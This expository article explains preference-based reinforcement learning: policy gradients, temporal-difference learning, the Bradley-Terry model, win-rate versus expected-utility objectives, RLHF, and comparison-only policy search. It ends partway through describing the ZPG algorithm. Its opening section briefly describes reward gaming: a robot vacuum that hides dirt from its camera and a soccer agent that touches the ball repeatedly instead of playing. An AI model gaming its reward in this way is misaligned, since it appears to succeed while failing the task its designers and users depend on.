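# Policy gradient and temporal-difference learning from preferences

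## Reinforcement learning and what it needs from a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting over a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action and arrives in a new state. In the standard setting, it also receives a number, the reward, and learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. Most of the field uses two families of algorithm. Policy gradient methods directly adjust the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total reward. Temporal-difference (TD) methods learn to predict future reward and use these predictions to guide the choice of action.

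Preference-based reinforcement learning keeps the states and actions but replaces the numerical reward with preferences, which are judgements that one action, state or whole trajectory is better than another, but not by how much. The argument for this is that a good reward is hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four difficulties. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the task, as a robot vacuum cleaner might by covering up dirt so that its camera no longer registers it. Second, a reward often has to guide the agent as well as define the goal, and the agent may follow the guidance at the expense of the goal. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a soccer agent that earns reward for contact with the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing. Third, some outcomes,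 such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, ought to carry an infinite penalty, but this breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite one. Fourth, when several aims compete, the designer has to decide how much weight each should get, which nobody may know. Comparisons help most clearly with the last two, since a doctor can rank two courses of treatment without assigning a number to a death. They help less with the vacuum cleaner, because a judge who sees only the camera's picture will also prefer the covered dirt.

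The field grew out of work published around 2011 and 2012 by Akrour, Fürnkranz, Wilson and their colleagues, among others. It is now best known through language models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. General surveys of reinforcement learning, such as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), give the subject its own chapter.

### States, actions and returns

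The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. In the version that Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Following a policy through a whole episode produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

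$$R(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts now, and it can change which action is best. Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of three states and a reward of 1 for leaving by the bottom end. With $\gamma = 0$, only the step that reaches the goal has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, going up from the middle state is as good as going down, because the agent can turn round and collect the reward later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going down from the middle is worth 0.9 and going up about 0.73, so the shorter route is better.

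Three functions measure how good things are under a given policy. The value function is the expected return from a state. The Q-function is the expected return from a state after a particular first action, with the policy choosing every action after that. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau) \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau) \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a],$$

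$$\mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Since $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own choices, the advantages in any state average to zero.

A problem with two choices is enough to work out values and advantages by hand. The agent picks A or B, then picks c or d, and the episode ends. Trajectory Ac is worth 2, Ad is worth 0, and Bc and Bd are worth 1 each. For now, these are ordinary rewards that arrive on the last step, with $\gamma = 1$. Under the uniform policy, which picks each action with probability one half, the state after A has value $(2+0)/2 = 1$ and the state after B has value $(1+1)/2 = 1$, so the start also has value 1. After A, action c has an advantage of $+1$ and d has an advantage of $-1$. At the start, A and B both have an advantage of zero, even though the best trajectory runs through A. A's advantage becomes positive only once the policy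 favours c over d after A.

### The policy gradient

Give the policy adjustable parameters $\theta$, for instance the weights of a neural network, and write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that it produces trajectory $\tau$. The expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, and its gradient is $\sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. In that form the gradient is of little use, because it is not an average over trajectories and the agent cannot estimate it by sampling them. The log-derivative identity, $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, turns it into one:

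$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product: the probability of the first state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each transition. Taking the logarithm makes the product a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The rest drop out:

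$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

To estimate the policy gradient, the agent can run its policy, add up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions it took, and multiply the sum by the return, which is a single number for the whole trajectory. It needs no model of the environment and no derivative of the reward.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the REINFORCE algorithms and proved that their average update is in a direction that increases expected reward. The proof also covers the episodic version relevant here, in which a network acts for a fixed number of steps and receives a single reward at the end.

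The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the return. A baseline may depend on the state but not on the action the agent has just taken. Under that condition it leaves the average alone, because the probabilities of the actions always sum to one:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

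In the small example, suppose a single parameter $x$ controls the choice after A, so that the probability of c is the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and start from $x = 0$, where c and d are equally likely. The derivative of the log-probability is $+\tfrac12$ for c and $-\tfrac12$ for d, and trajectories through B do not involve $x$. Without a baseline, Ac contributes $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$ and Ad contributes $0 \times (-\tfrac12) = 0$. Each occurs a quarter of the time, so the average is $\tfrac14$. With a baseline of 1, the value of the state after A, Ac contributes $1 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ and Ad, which contributed nothing before, now contributes the same amount, $(-1) \times (-\tfrac12) = \tfrac12$. The average is still $\tfrac14$, but the variance falls from $\tfrac{3}{16}$ to $\tfrac{1}{16}$.

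Williams had no theoretical reason to choose one baseline over another, but there was strong experimental evidence for baselines that track recent reward. In one set of simulations, the learner drew its guesses from a normal distribution and adapted both the mean and the spread. When rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the spread could shrink to zero before the mean reached a peak in the reward, and the search stopped there. Even if its updates point in the right direction on average, a simple learner with two actions has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

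The other weakness of the episodic version is that it learns slowly. As Williams observed, it spreads credit or blame evenly over every past step. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so when rewards arrive step by step, the algorithm can improve on this by multiplying each action's term by only the rewards from that step onward. It cannot do this when the whole trajectory receives a single number.

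### Temporal-difference learning

TD learning starts from a fact about value functions. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, which is the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big].$$

An estimate $V$ that is wrong will generally violate this equation somewhere, and each step the agent takes gives a sample of the violation. The TD error is the gap between the two sides for one observed step, and the simplest algorithm, TD(0), moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward closing it:

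$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\, \delta_t.$$

Suppose every estimate in the example starts at zero, $\eta = \tfrac12$, and the agent follows Ac twice. On the first pass, the start state's estimate stays at zero because the estimate for the state after A is still zero when the start is updated. The estimate for the state after A then rises to 1. On the second pass, the start state's estimate therefore rises to $\tfrac12$, and the estimate for the state after A rises to 1.5. The reward's effect moves back one step per episode. If the agent goes on to sample all four trajectories equally often and $\eta$ shrinks at a suitable rate, every estimate converges to 1.

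The target for one estimate contains another estimate, a practice known as bootstrapping. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained its appeal with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD learner can raise its forecast for days like Monday on Tuesday, while a method that learns only from final outcomes has to wait until Saturday. Bootstrapping also improves accuracy. Suppose long experience shows that a board position loses nine games in ten. A new position leads to it, but the game ends in a win. A method that learns only from final outcomes will rate the new position as winning. TD learning will rate it as bad, which is almost certainly right, because the estimate for the familiar position draws on many games and the win is a single game.

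The risk is that errors feed on themselves. With a separate table entry for each state this does no lasting harm. Chi and colleagues give the reason for the closely related equation that defines the best achievable Q-function,

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Replacing an estimate of $Q^*$ with the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation multiplies its largest error by at most $\gamma$, so for $\gamma$ below 1, repetition drives the error to zero. This argument fails for a neural network, because changing the estimate for one state also changes it for others. Murphy describes the dangerous combination of function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from data generated by another), known as the deadly triad. A standard counterexample has seven states, two actions, and a reward of zero everywhere,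 so the correct value is zero in every state. The approximator can represent this value exactly, yet TD(0) with off-policy data sends the parameters to infinity. TD(0) does converge with a linear approximator when the data comes from the policy being evaluated.

Many algorithms combine both ideas. An actor-critic method trains a policy by policy gradient and uses a value function learned by TD, called the critic, to estimate how good the policy's actions are. The critic reduces noise in the gradient but introduces its own errors. PPO and GRPO are both policy gradient algorithms used for language models, but only PPO trains a critic.

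### Where each algorithm uses a number

The policy gradient requires one number per trajectory, no matter how that number is produced. TD learning requires one per step, because $r_t$ appears in every update. Sutton's original formulation, in which a sequence of observations ends in a single outcome, also meets this requirement, because it amounts to a reward of zero at every step except the last.

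If the agent receives only a total reward, the total must be divided among the steps, but it does not determine how. In the earlier example, adding $x$ to the reward for choosing A and subtracting $x$ from the reward on the next step leaves all four returns unchanged, along with the policy gradient computed from them, but lowers the value of the state after A from 1 to $1 - x$. This is an instance of what Murphy presents as potential-based reward shaping, a family of reward changes that shift every return from a given start by the same constant. A person who compares whole trajectories cannot detect such a change, but every TD error involving the state after A depends on it.

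Preferences leave out both the division into steps and how much each trajectory is worth, and expected return is an average of those amounts. If Ac is worth 3 instead of 2, the ranking of the four trajectories stays the same, but under the uniform policy A is worth 1.5 and B is worth 1, so the policy gradient pushes the first choice toward A. If Ac is worth 1.5, the ranking is still the same, but A is worth 0.75 and the gradient pushes toward B. Even a complete and correct ranking therefore does not determine the sign of the policy gradient. In a world without chance, a ranking is enough if the agent only has to find the best trajectory, which is Ac in all three cases. It is not enough when an action can lead to several outcomes and the agent has to weigh a gamble against a certain outcome.

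### Preferences and the Bradley-Terry model

The commonest way to get the amounts back is to assume that the judge makes mistakes of a particular kind. Wirth and colleagues describe the general situation: for each pair of trajectories there is some probability that the judge prefers the first, the agent does not know these probabilities, and it sees only a sample of the judge's answers. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies a formula for the probabilities. It assumes that each trajectory has a latent utility $u(\tau)$, the number it is worth to the judge, which the agent never sees. The chance of preferring one trajectory to another is then the logistic function of the difference:

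$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{u(\tau_1)}}{e^{u(\tau_1)} + e^{u(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(u(\tau_1) - u(\tau_2)\big).$$

Now hide the four numbers of the example from the agent and treat them as latent utilities. The judge's answers follow these probabilities:

| First trajectory | Second trajectory | Difference in latent utility | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | Ad | 2 | 0.88 |
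| Ac | Bc or Bd | 1 | 0.73 |
| Bc or Bd | Ad | 1 | 0.73 |
| Bc | Bd | 0 | 0.50 |

The frequency of the answers now provides the information that the ranking lacked. If Ac were worth 3, the judge would prefer it to Bc 88% of the time instead of 73%, and if it were worth 1.5, 62% of the time. An agent can tell the three cases apart, and so recover the sign of its gradient, if it has dozens of answers about the same pair or a model that pools what it learns across many pairs.

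All of this depends on the judge's inconsistency having the assumed form. A judge who never errs prefers Ac to Bc every time, whether Ac is worth 1.5 or 3, so the amounts can't be recovered from the comparisons. Comparisons can never determine the zero point, since adding 10 to every latent utility leaves their differences unchanged. This is harmless for the policy gradient, because adding a constant to every return acts like changing the baseline, which does not alter the average gradient.

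The model also restricts which sets of preferences can occur, because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The odds of Ac over Bc are $e$ to 1, about 2.7, and so are the odds of Bc over Ad. The odds of Ac over Ad must therefore be $e^2$ to 1, about 7.4, which corresponds to the probability of 0.88 in the table. No assignment of latent utilities fits a judge who more often than not prefers Ac to Bc, Bc to Ad, and Ad to Ac.

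## What people compare, and what the agent then maximises

The learning problem does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Wirth and colleagues define it as a Markov decision process with preferences. This adds a distribution over starting states to the usual model and replaces the reward with $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$, the probability that the judge prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$.

These probabilities need not come from latent utilities. A common, weaker simplification is that $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = 1 - \rho(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)$, meaning the judge always picks one of the two. This excludes a judge who cannot compare a fast trajectory with a safe one. Experimenters sometimes let the judge decline to choose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let people mark two video clips as equally good, which counted as half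 a vote for each. People could also mark the clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers then discarded the pair.

### Actions, states and trajectories

An action preference ranks two actions in the same state. If the judge ranks them by their long-run results, the algorithm can simply pick the favoured action in each state and generalise to states the judge has not seen. Long-run results are hard to judge, however, because they depend on what the agent does next. In the earlier two-step example, A and B are equally good first actions if the agent then chooses at random, but A is better if the agent then chooses c. Judging only the immediate effect of an action avoids this difficulty, but the algorithm then cannot weigh a good action in one state against a bad action in another.

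A state preference ranks two states, so it links different parts of the environment. Wirth and colleagues define it to mean that some action in the preferred state is better than every action in the other. By that definition, the state after A beats the state after B, because Ac is the best trajectory. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz, has a stricter definition, under which the preference must hold whatever the agent does next. Neither state then beats the other, because A can lead to both the best trajectory, Ac, and the worst, Ad. To act on long-term state preferences, the algorithm has to know which actions lead to which states. Short-term state preferences leave it unclear whether a single visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to a good one.

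In a trajectory preference, the judge says which of two completed sequences of events was better. This is the easiest kind of preference for the judge to give, because it requires no forecasting, and it is the most common form of feedback. It is also the most general, since an action preference is formally a preference between two one-step trajectories. The drawback is that the algorithm has to work out which steps were responsible for the preference, which is the credit assignment problem.

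### The same start and no discounting

Most methods compare trajectories that begin in the same state, because otherwise the answer may reflect the starting point and not the agent's choices. If a doctor prefers the record of a patient who arrived with a mild illness to that of a patient who arrived close to death, the preference is little evidence about which treatment was better. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starts. Wirth and Fürnkranz satisfy the condition formally by adding an artificial first state from which the real one is drawn at random, but the judge still has to compare an easy case with a hard one. For language models, comparing two responses to the same prompt meets the condition without this device.

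Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset their simulated robots and Atari games to a chosen state, so people compared clips of one to two seconds that generally began in different states. This is sound if people judge what happens during the clip and ignore how good the agent's situation was at the start. The researchers acknowledged that different starting states make the answers harder to interpret, but their agents still learned most of the tasks.

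Discounting is usually absent too. The formal definition has a discount factor, but in Wirth and colleagues' survey, every method that adds up a utility for each step sets it to 1, so that the judge does not have to consider how much a later event counts. The sum stays finite because the trajectories are finite. Christiano and colleagues interpret the omission as an assumption that people do not care when something happens within a clip. They also consider it reasonable to discount, or to infer each person's discount rate.

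Discounting hardly matters over two seconds, but it can reverse a preference over a long episode. A judge who doesn't discount would prefer a reward of 3 after twenty steps to a reward of 1 now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward counts for only 0.36, so an agent trained with that discount factor would choose the option the judge rejected.

### Three objectives

People compare trajectories, but the agent has to choose a policy, which can produce many different trajectories. Wirth and Fürnkranz regard moving from preferences over trajectories to preferences over policies as the key to defining the learning problem. The strictest rule is dominance, which prefers a policy only if every trajectory it can produce beats every trajectory the other policy can produce. This rule never applies if both policies give every action some probability. Stochastic dominance is a weaker condition. It requires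 that, for any given trajectory, the better policy is at least as likely as the other to produce one that is as good or better. When this condition holds, the ranking of trajectories is enough to choose between the policies; otherwise, the algorithm needs a further rule.

One rule is to make preferred trajectories more probable. If $\tau_i^+$ won the $i$-th comparison and $\tau_i^-$ lost it, the agent maximises

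$$F(\pi) = \sum_i \alpha_i \big[p_\pi(\tau_i^+) - p_\pi(\tau_i^-)\big],$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that comparison. Another is to maximise expected latent utility, with $u$ in place of the return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[u(\tau)].$$

The agent can also maximise its win rate against an opponent $\pi'$, the probability that the judge prefers its trajectory to the opponent's:

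$$W(\pi, \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi,\, \tau' \sim \pi'}\big[\rho(\tau \succ \tau')\big].$$

### A gamble on which they disagree

Suppose policy P always yields a trajectory with a latent utility of 1, while policy Q yields 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Neither stochastically dominates the other, since P is more likely to reach 1 and Q is more likely to reach 10. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For the first objective, each of the three possible pairs of trajectories appears once, with equal weight, and the better trajectory wins.

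| Objective | P | Q | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making preferred trajectories more probable | 0 | −0.8 | P |
| Expected latent utility | 1 | 3 | Q |
| Win rate against the other policy | 51.2% | 48.8% | P |

The first objective does not account for how much a trajectory is worth, and its result depends on which trajectories the judge was asked to compare. If the comparison of 10 with 1 is weighted more than about 1.6 times as heavily as each of the others, the objective switches to Q. Wirth and colleagues argue that comparisons among the best trajectories should normally carry the most weight. The methods they surveyed weight comparisons equally, but most of the comparisons are between good trajectories, which has a similar effect.

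The win rate depends on the amounts only through the logistic function, which is almost flat for large differences. Q's good outcome beats P 99.99% of the time and its bad outcome 27% of the time, so Q's win rate is $0.3 \times 0.9999 + 0.7 \times 0.27 = 0.488$. If the good outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 10, Q's expected utility would rise from 3 to 300, but its win rate would still be 48.8%.

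An agent can use the win rate as its return by scoring 1 for each comparison it wins and 0 for each it loses. The policy gradient formula then applies unchanged, but it gives the gradient of $W$ rather than $J$. The three trajectories, whose latent utilities are 10, 1 and 0, have average returns of 0.9999, 0.5 and 0.27 against P. An agent that starts with an even mixture of P and Q and trains against P therefore learns to play P.

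The choice of opponent can reverse this. Against a policy that always yields 5, P wins 2% of comparisons and Q wins 30%, so the same agent would learn to play Q. Maximising the win rate favours safe play against a weak opponent and gambling against a strong one, even though the latent utilities are the same.

### What a preference probability measures

One objective averages the log-odds of preferences, and the other averages their probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in latent utility. Q's average log-odds against P are $0.3 \times 9 + 0.7 \times (-1) = 2$, which is its lead in expected utility. But Q's average probability of being preferred to P is below one half.

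Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) discuss this in an appendix on the Bradley-Terry model in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*. Their agents maximise a preference margin, a number for each pair of outcomes that measures how strongly one is preferable to the other and changes sign when the two are swapped. They interpret it as the utility someone would trade to get one outcome instead of the other. One way to obtain a margin is to subtract one half from the preference probability. If the answers come from a Bradley-Terry judge, the best policy by this margin can differ from the best policy by the judge's reward. In the example, Q's average margin over P is $-0.012$.

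The remedy is to fit the margin $M$ through the logistic function, which models the judge as $\rho = \sigma(M)$. Under ideal conditions, the fitted margin is the difference in reward, Q's average margin is $+2$, and the two optimal policies are the same.

The right margin depends on why the judge's answers vary. If one person has stable utilities and makes random errors, a probability of 73% is a noisy measurement of a utility difference of 1, and taking log-odds recovers it. If the 73% is a share of people, it is closer to a vote, and there may be no single utility to recover. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret a preference probability as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another.

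### When the objectives agree

The conflict disappears when an agent has complete control over its trajectories. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that under the Bradley-Terry model the same unrestricted policy maximises both expected utility and the win rate against every opponent. This policy always produces the trajectory with the highest latent utility. Q cannot do this because whether it gets 10 or 0 depends on chance.

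A language model chooses every token of its response, so chance in the environment is not an obstacle, but restrictions on the model can still make the objectives favour different policies. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose latent utilities are 0, $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) and $\ln 9$ (about 2.20). An unrestricted model would always give the last. If the model must give the worst response exactly twice the probability of the best, the highest expected utility it can reach is 0.73, by giving the worst two thirds of the time and the best one third. Always giving the middle response yields only 0.69 but wins 50 in 99 comparisons against that mixture.

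Developers create a softer restriction of this kind when they penalise a model for drifting from a reference model. With a standard form of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, up to a common factor, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda = 1$ and two responses have latent utilities of 10 and 1, using utility as the score multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by $e^9$, about 8,100. Using a win rate, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies them by at most $e$, about 2.7. A smaller $\lambda$ would raise that limit, but no single value makes the win-rate policy match the utility policy for every pair, because the logistic function is curved.

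### The case for the win rate

The win rate needs no theory of the judge's errors. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward to comparisons and trains on it. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry model's inability to capture diverse and possibly cyclic preferences a critical limitation of RLHF. Munos and colleagues prove that when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the judges compared, so two developers who question the same population can end up with different rewards. A model that predicts the preference probability from both responses largely avoids this.

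Zhang and Ranganath make the stronger claim that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can support. They require an evaluation to meet two conditions. When each side can give only one response, a higher preference probability must mean a higher score. When there are many responses, each comparison must count in proportion to how often the two sides produce it. Only an average of some increasing function of the preference probability meets both conditions. This excludes many common measures but leaves open the choice between P and Q. Log-odds are an increasing function of probability, so under the Bradley-Terry model expected utility also meets the conditions, up to a constant.

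Disagreement among users is a better reason to doubt that a fitted reward measures utility. Suppose 60% of users prefer response X to response Y by 2 units, 40% prefer Y by 10, and each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. X wins 53% of comparisons, although Y is better by 2.8 units on average. A single reward fitted to the pooled answers also ranks X higher, because it is fitted only to that 53% win rate. Replacing the win rate with a fitted reward therefore does not recover how strongly the minority prefers Y.

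*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility such pooling can lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility, so lower is better. Let $\beta$ be how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time, has a distortion of about $\beta/2$, the lowest that any method can guarantee. RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\beta$ even without a penalty for drift. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$ or be unbounded, depending on how the developers sample the pairs. Nash learning, which is based on win rates, therefore gives the better guarantee of average utility, but a worst-case bound does not show that it does better for a typical population.

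### The case against

The insensitivity to amounts is most serious when the rare outcome is a disaster. A policy that yields 2 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05 beats P in 69% of comparisons, because it is slightly better almost every time, but its expected utility is −3.1. A cancer treatment that is a little more comfortable for most patients but kills one in twenty could win most comparisons for the same reason. A developer who trusts the Bradley-Terry model and has one consistent judge has good reason to use the log-odds here. But the developer can rarely tell from the data how bad the disaster is, since the judge rejects −100 and −10 almost equally often.

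In practice, the choice of objective may matter less than whether training succeeds. Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets, using another model as the judge. They compared training on the plain win rate, its logarithm and its log-odds, with four penalty strengths and three ways of estimating the judge's preferences. No version was consistently best. On one dataset, with a Bradley-Terry reward, the best log-odds run won 70.5% of comparisons with the starting model and the best plain run won 69.9%. A run's reduction in training loss predicted its final win rate better than its objective did. But Zhang and Ranganath scored every model by win rate, so their results can't show a loss of expected utility like the one that separates P from Q.

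## Policy search that uses comparisons alone

An agent can improve its policy without estimating a reward. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, acts with both versions, and moves the parameters toward the version the judge prefers. The method doesn't have to assign credit to individual steps of the trajectory, because it credits the result to the change in parameters. The latent utility can therefore be any function of the whole trajectory. The drawback is that each comparison gives at most one bit of information, about one direction in a space with as many dimensions as the policy has parameters.

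### Early methods, 2009 to 2014

The oldest of these methods comes from web search. A search engine cannot observe how useful a page of results is, but it can mix the results of two ranking functions into one list and see whose results the user clicks. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, made this into a learning problem in which the only available action is to compare two points in a parameter space. The literature on such problems, which Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021) survey in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, has since grown large. The original algorithm draws a random direction $z$ of length 1, compares the current parameters $\theta$ with $\theta + \mu z$, and updates by

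$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta + \eta z & \text{if } \theta + \mu z \text{ wins,} \\ \theta & \text{if it loses.} \end{cases}$$

Because each direction is as likely as its opposite, the average update follows the gradient of the win rate against the current parameters, smoothed over a radius of $\mu$.

The updates are right on average, but whether a single update helps is nearly random. Suppose that a step of length $\mu$ along the gradient would win 60% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. With 367 parameters, a random step of the same length typically has a nineteenth of that effect, in either direction, so it wins about 50.5% or 49.5% of the time. The learner therefore accepts harmful changes almost as often as helpful ones, and it improves only because of the small difference.

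For each ranking function compared, Yue and Joachims take the share of users who would prefer the best function to it and subtract one half. Regret is the sum of these differences over both functions in every comparison. If utility is a strictly concave function of the parameters, so that it has a single peak, regret after $T$ comparisons is at most of order $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Halving the bound on average regret thus takes 16 times as many comparisons, and keeping it constant when the number of parameters doubles takes four times as many. In a simulation with 367 features and 10 million comparisons, the algorithm reached a ranking quality of 0.596 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.612 for a standard supervised method that had labels for individual documents. Collecting 10 million comparisons is feasible from clicks on a search engine but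 not from a panel of doctors.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, spent computation to save questions. They assume that the expert has a target policy in mind. Each query shows two short trajectories from the same state, and the expert picks the one closer to what the target policy would have done. Let $D(\tau)$ be the expected distance between $\tau$ and a trajectory of the target policy, summed over the states and actions at each step. The expert prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

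$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D(\tau_2) - D(\tau_1)}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ sets how often the expert errs. The learner starts from a normal distribution over the target's parameters. By Bayes' rule, each answer then shifts probability toward the parameters that predicted it. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the learner draws samples from it, simulating trajectories as it goes, and adopts the most probable sample as its policy.

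The distribution can also help choose which questions to ask. One strategy draws two policies from it and asks about a state where their trajectories differ widely. A second strategy estimates how much each possible question would change the distribution, but is about ten times slower. On a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, 50 questions chosen by the second strategy worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

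These counts are low partly because the policies had only 12 to 100 parameters, the learner had an accurate simulator, and the automated expert answered using the same distance formula that the learner assumed. A real judge may care about results, which closeness to the best trajectory predicts poorly. In the earlier two-step example, the best trajectory is Ac. Ad differs from it only in the last action, while Bc differs in the first action and the state that follows. The formula therefore ranks Ad above Bc, even though Ad is the worst of the four trajectories.

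*Evolutionary Direct Policy Search Using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) presents a third method, which grew out of a 2013 workshop paper. The method starts from an evolution strategy, which samples a population of parameter vectors, keeps the best few, and samples the next population around them. Such a strategy uses only the ranking of its candidates, so win rates can replace returns. To rank the candidates, a racing algorithm draws trajectories from each policy, compares every trajectory of one with every trajectory of another, and puts a confidence interval around each win rate. A pair is settled once its interval excludes one half. Because win rates can form cycles, the algorithm scores each candidate by how many others it beats.

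With $K$ candidates, a cap of $n_{\max}$ trajectories for each and a permitted error probability $\alpha$, a candidate needs at most about

$$n = \frac{1}{4\Delta^2} \ln \frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\alpha}$$

trajectories, where $\Delta$ is the distance from one half of its closest win rate. Take two candidates, an error probability of 5% and a cap of 100,000. If one policy wins 70% of comparisons, as P does against Q in the earlier gamble when the judge never errs, the bound is 104 trajectories each. If it wins 51%, the bound is about 41,500. Late in a search, when all the candidates are similar, most races are of the second kind.

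Even 104 trajectories from each policy make 10,816 pairs, too many for a person to judge, and the experiments used a formula instead. A policy with two parameters set the monthly dose in a simulated six-month cancer treatment. The formula ranked a surviving patient above a dead one, and one survivor above another only if the first did at least as well on both worst toxicity and final tumour size. In a version of the simulation with higher survival, methods trained on these comparisons kept more patients alive than methods trained on a numerical reward that scored a death as −60. But measured by that reward, the comparison-trained methods did no better than random or constant doses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded that the reward did not express the real objective, the same objection to arbitrary penalties that motivates the whole field.

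### Estimating the policy gradient from votes

The evolution strategy and the search-engine algorithm both record which policy won and discard by how much. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, recover the amount. "Zeroth-order" means that the method uses the values of a function and not its derivatives. They assume a known link function $\sigma$, which turns a difference in latent utility into the probability of a preference. In the Bradley-Terry model it is the logistic function. Each update of their algorithm, ZPG, has five steps:

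1. Draw a random direction $z$ of length 1 and form a perturbed policy with parameters $\theta + \mu z$.
2. Run the current policy and the perturbed policy $N$ times each, which gives $N$ pairs of trajectories.
3. Ask $M$ judges about each pair. Let $p_n$ be the share who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory in pair $n$, and pull any share too close to 0 or 1 back to a fixed limit.
4. Turn each share into a difference in latent utility, $\sigma^{-1}(p_n)$, and average the differences.
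5. Step along the perturbation, forwards if the average is positive and backwards if it is negative:

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu} \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sigma^{-1}(p_n) \right] z, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \hat g.$$

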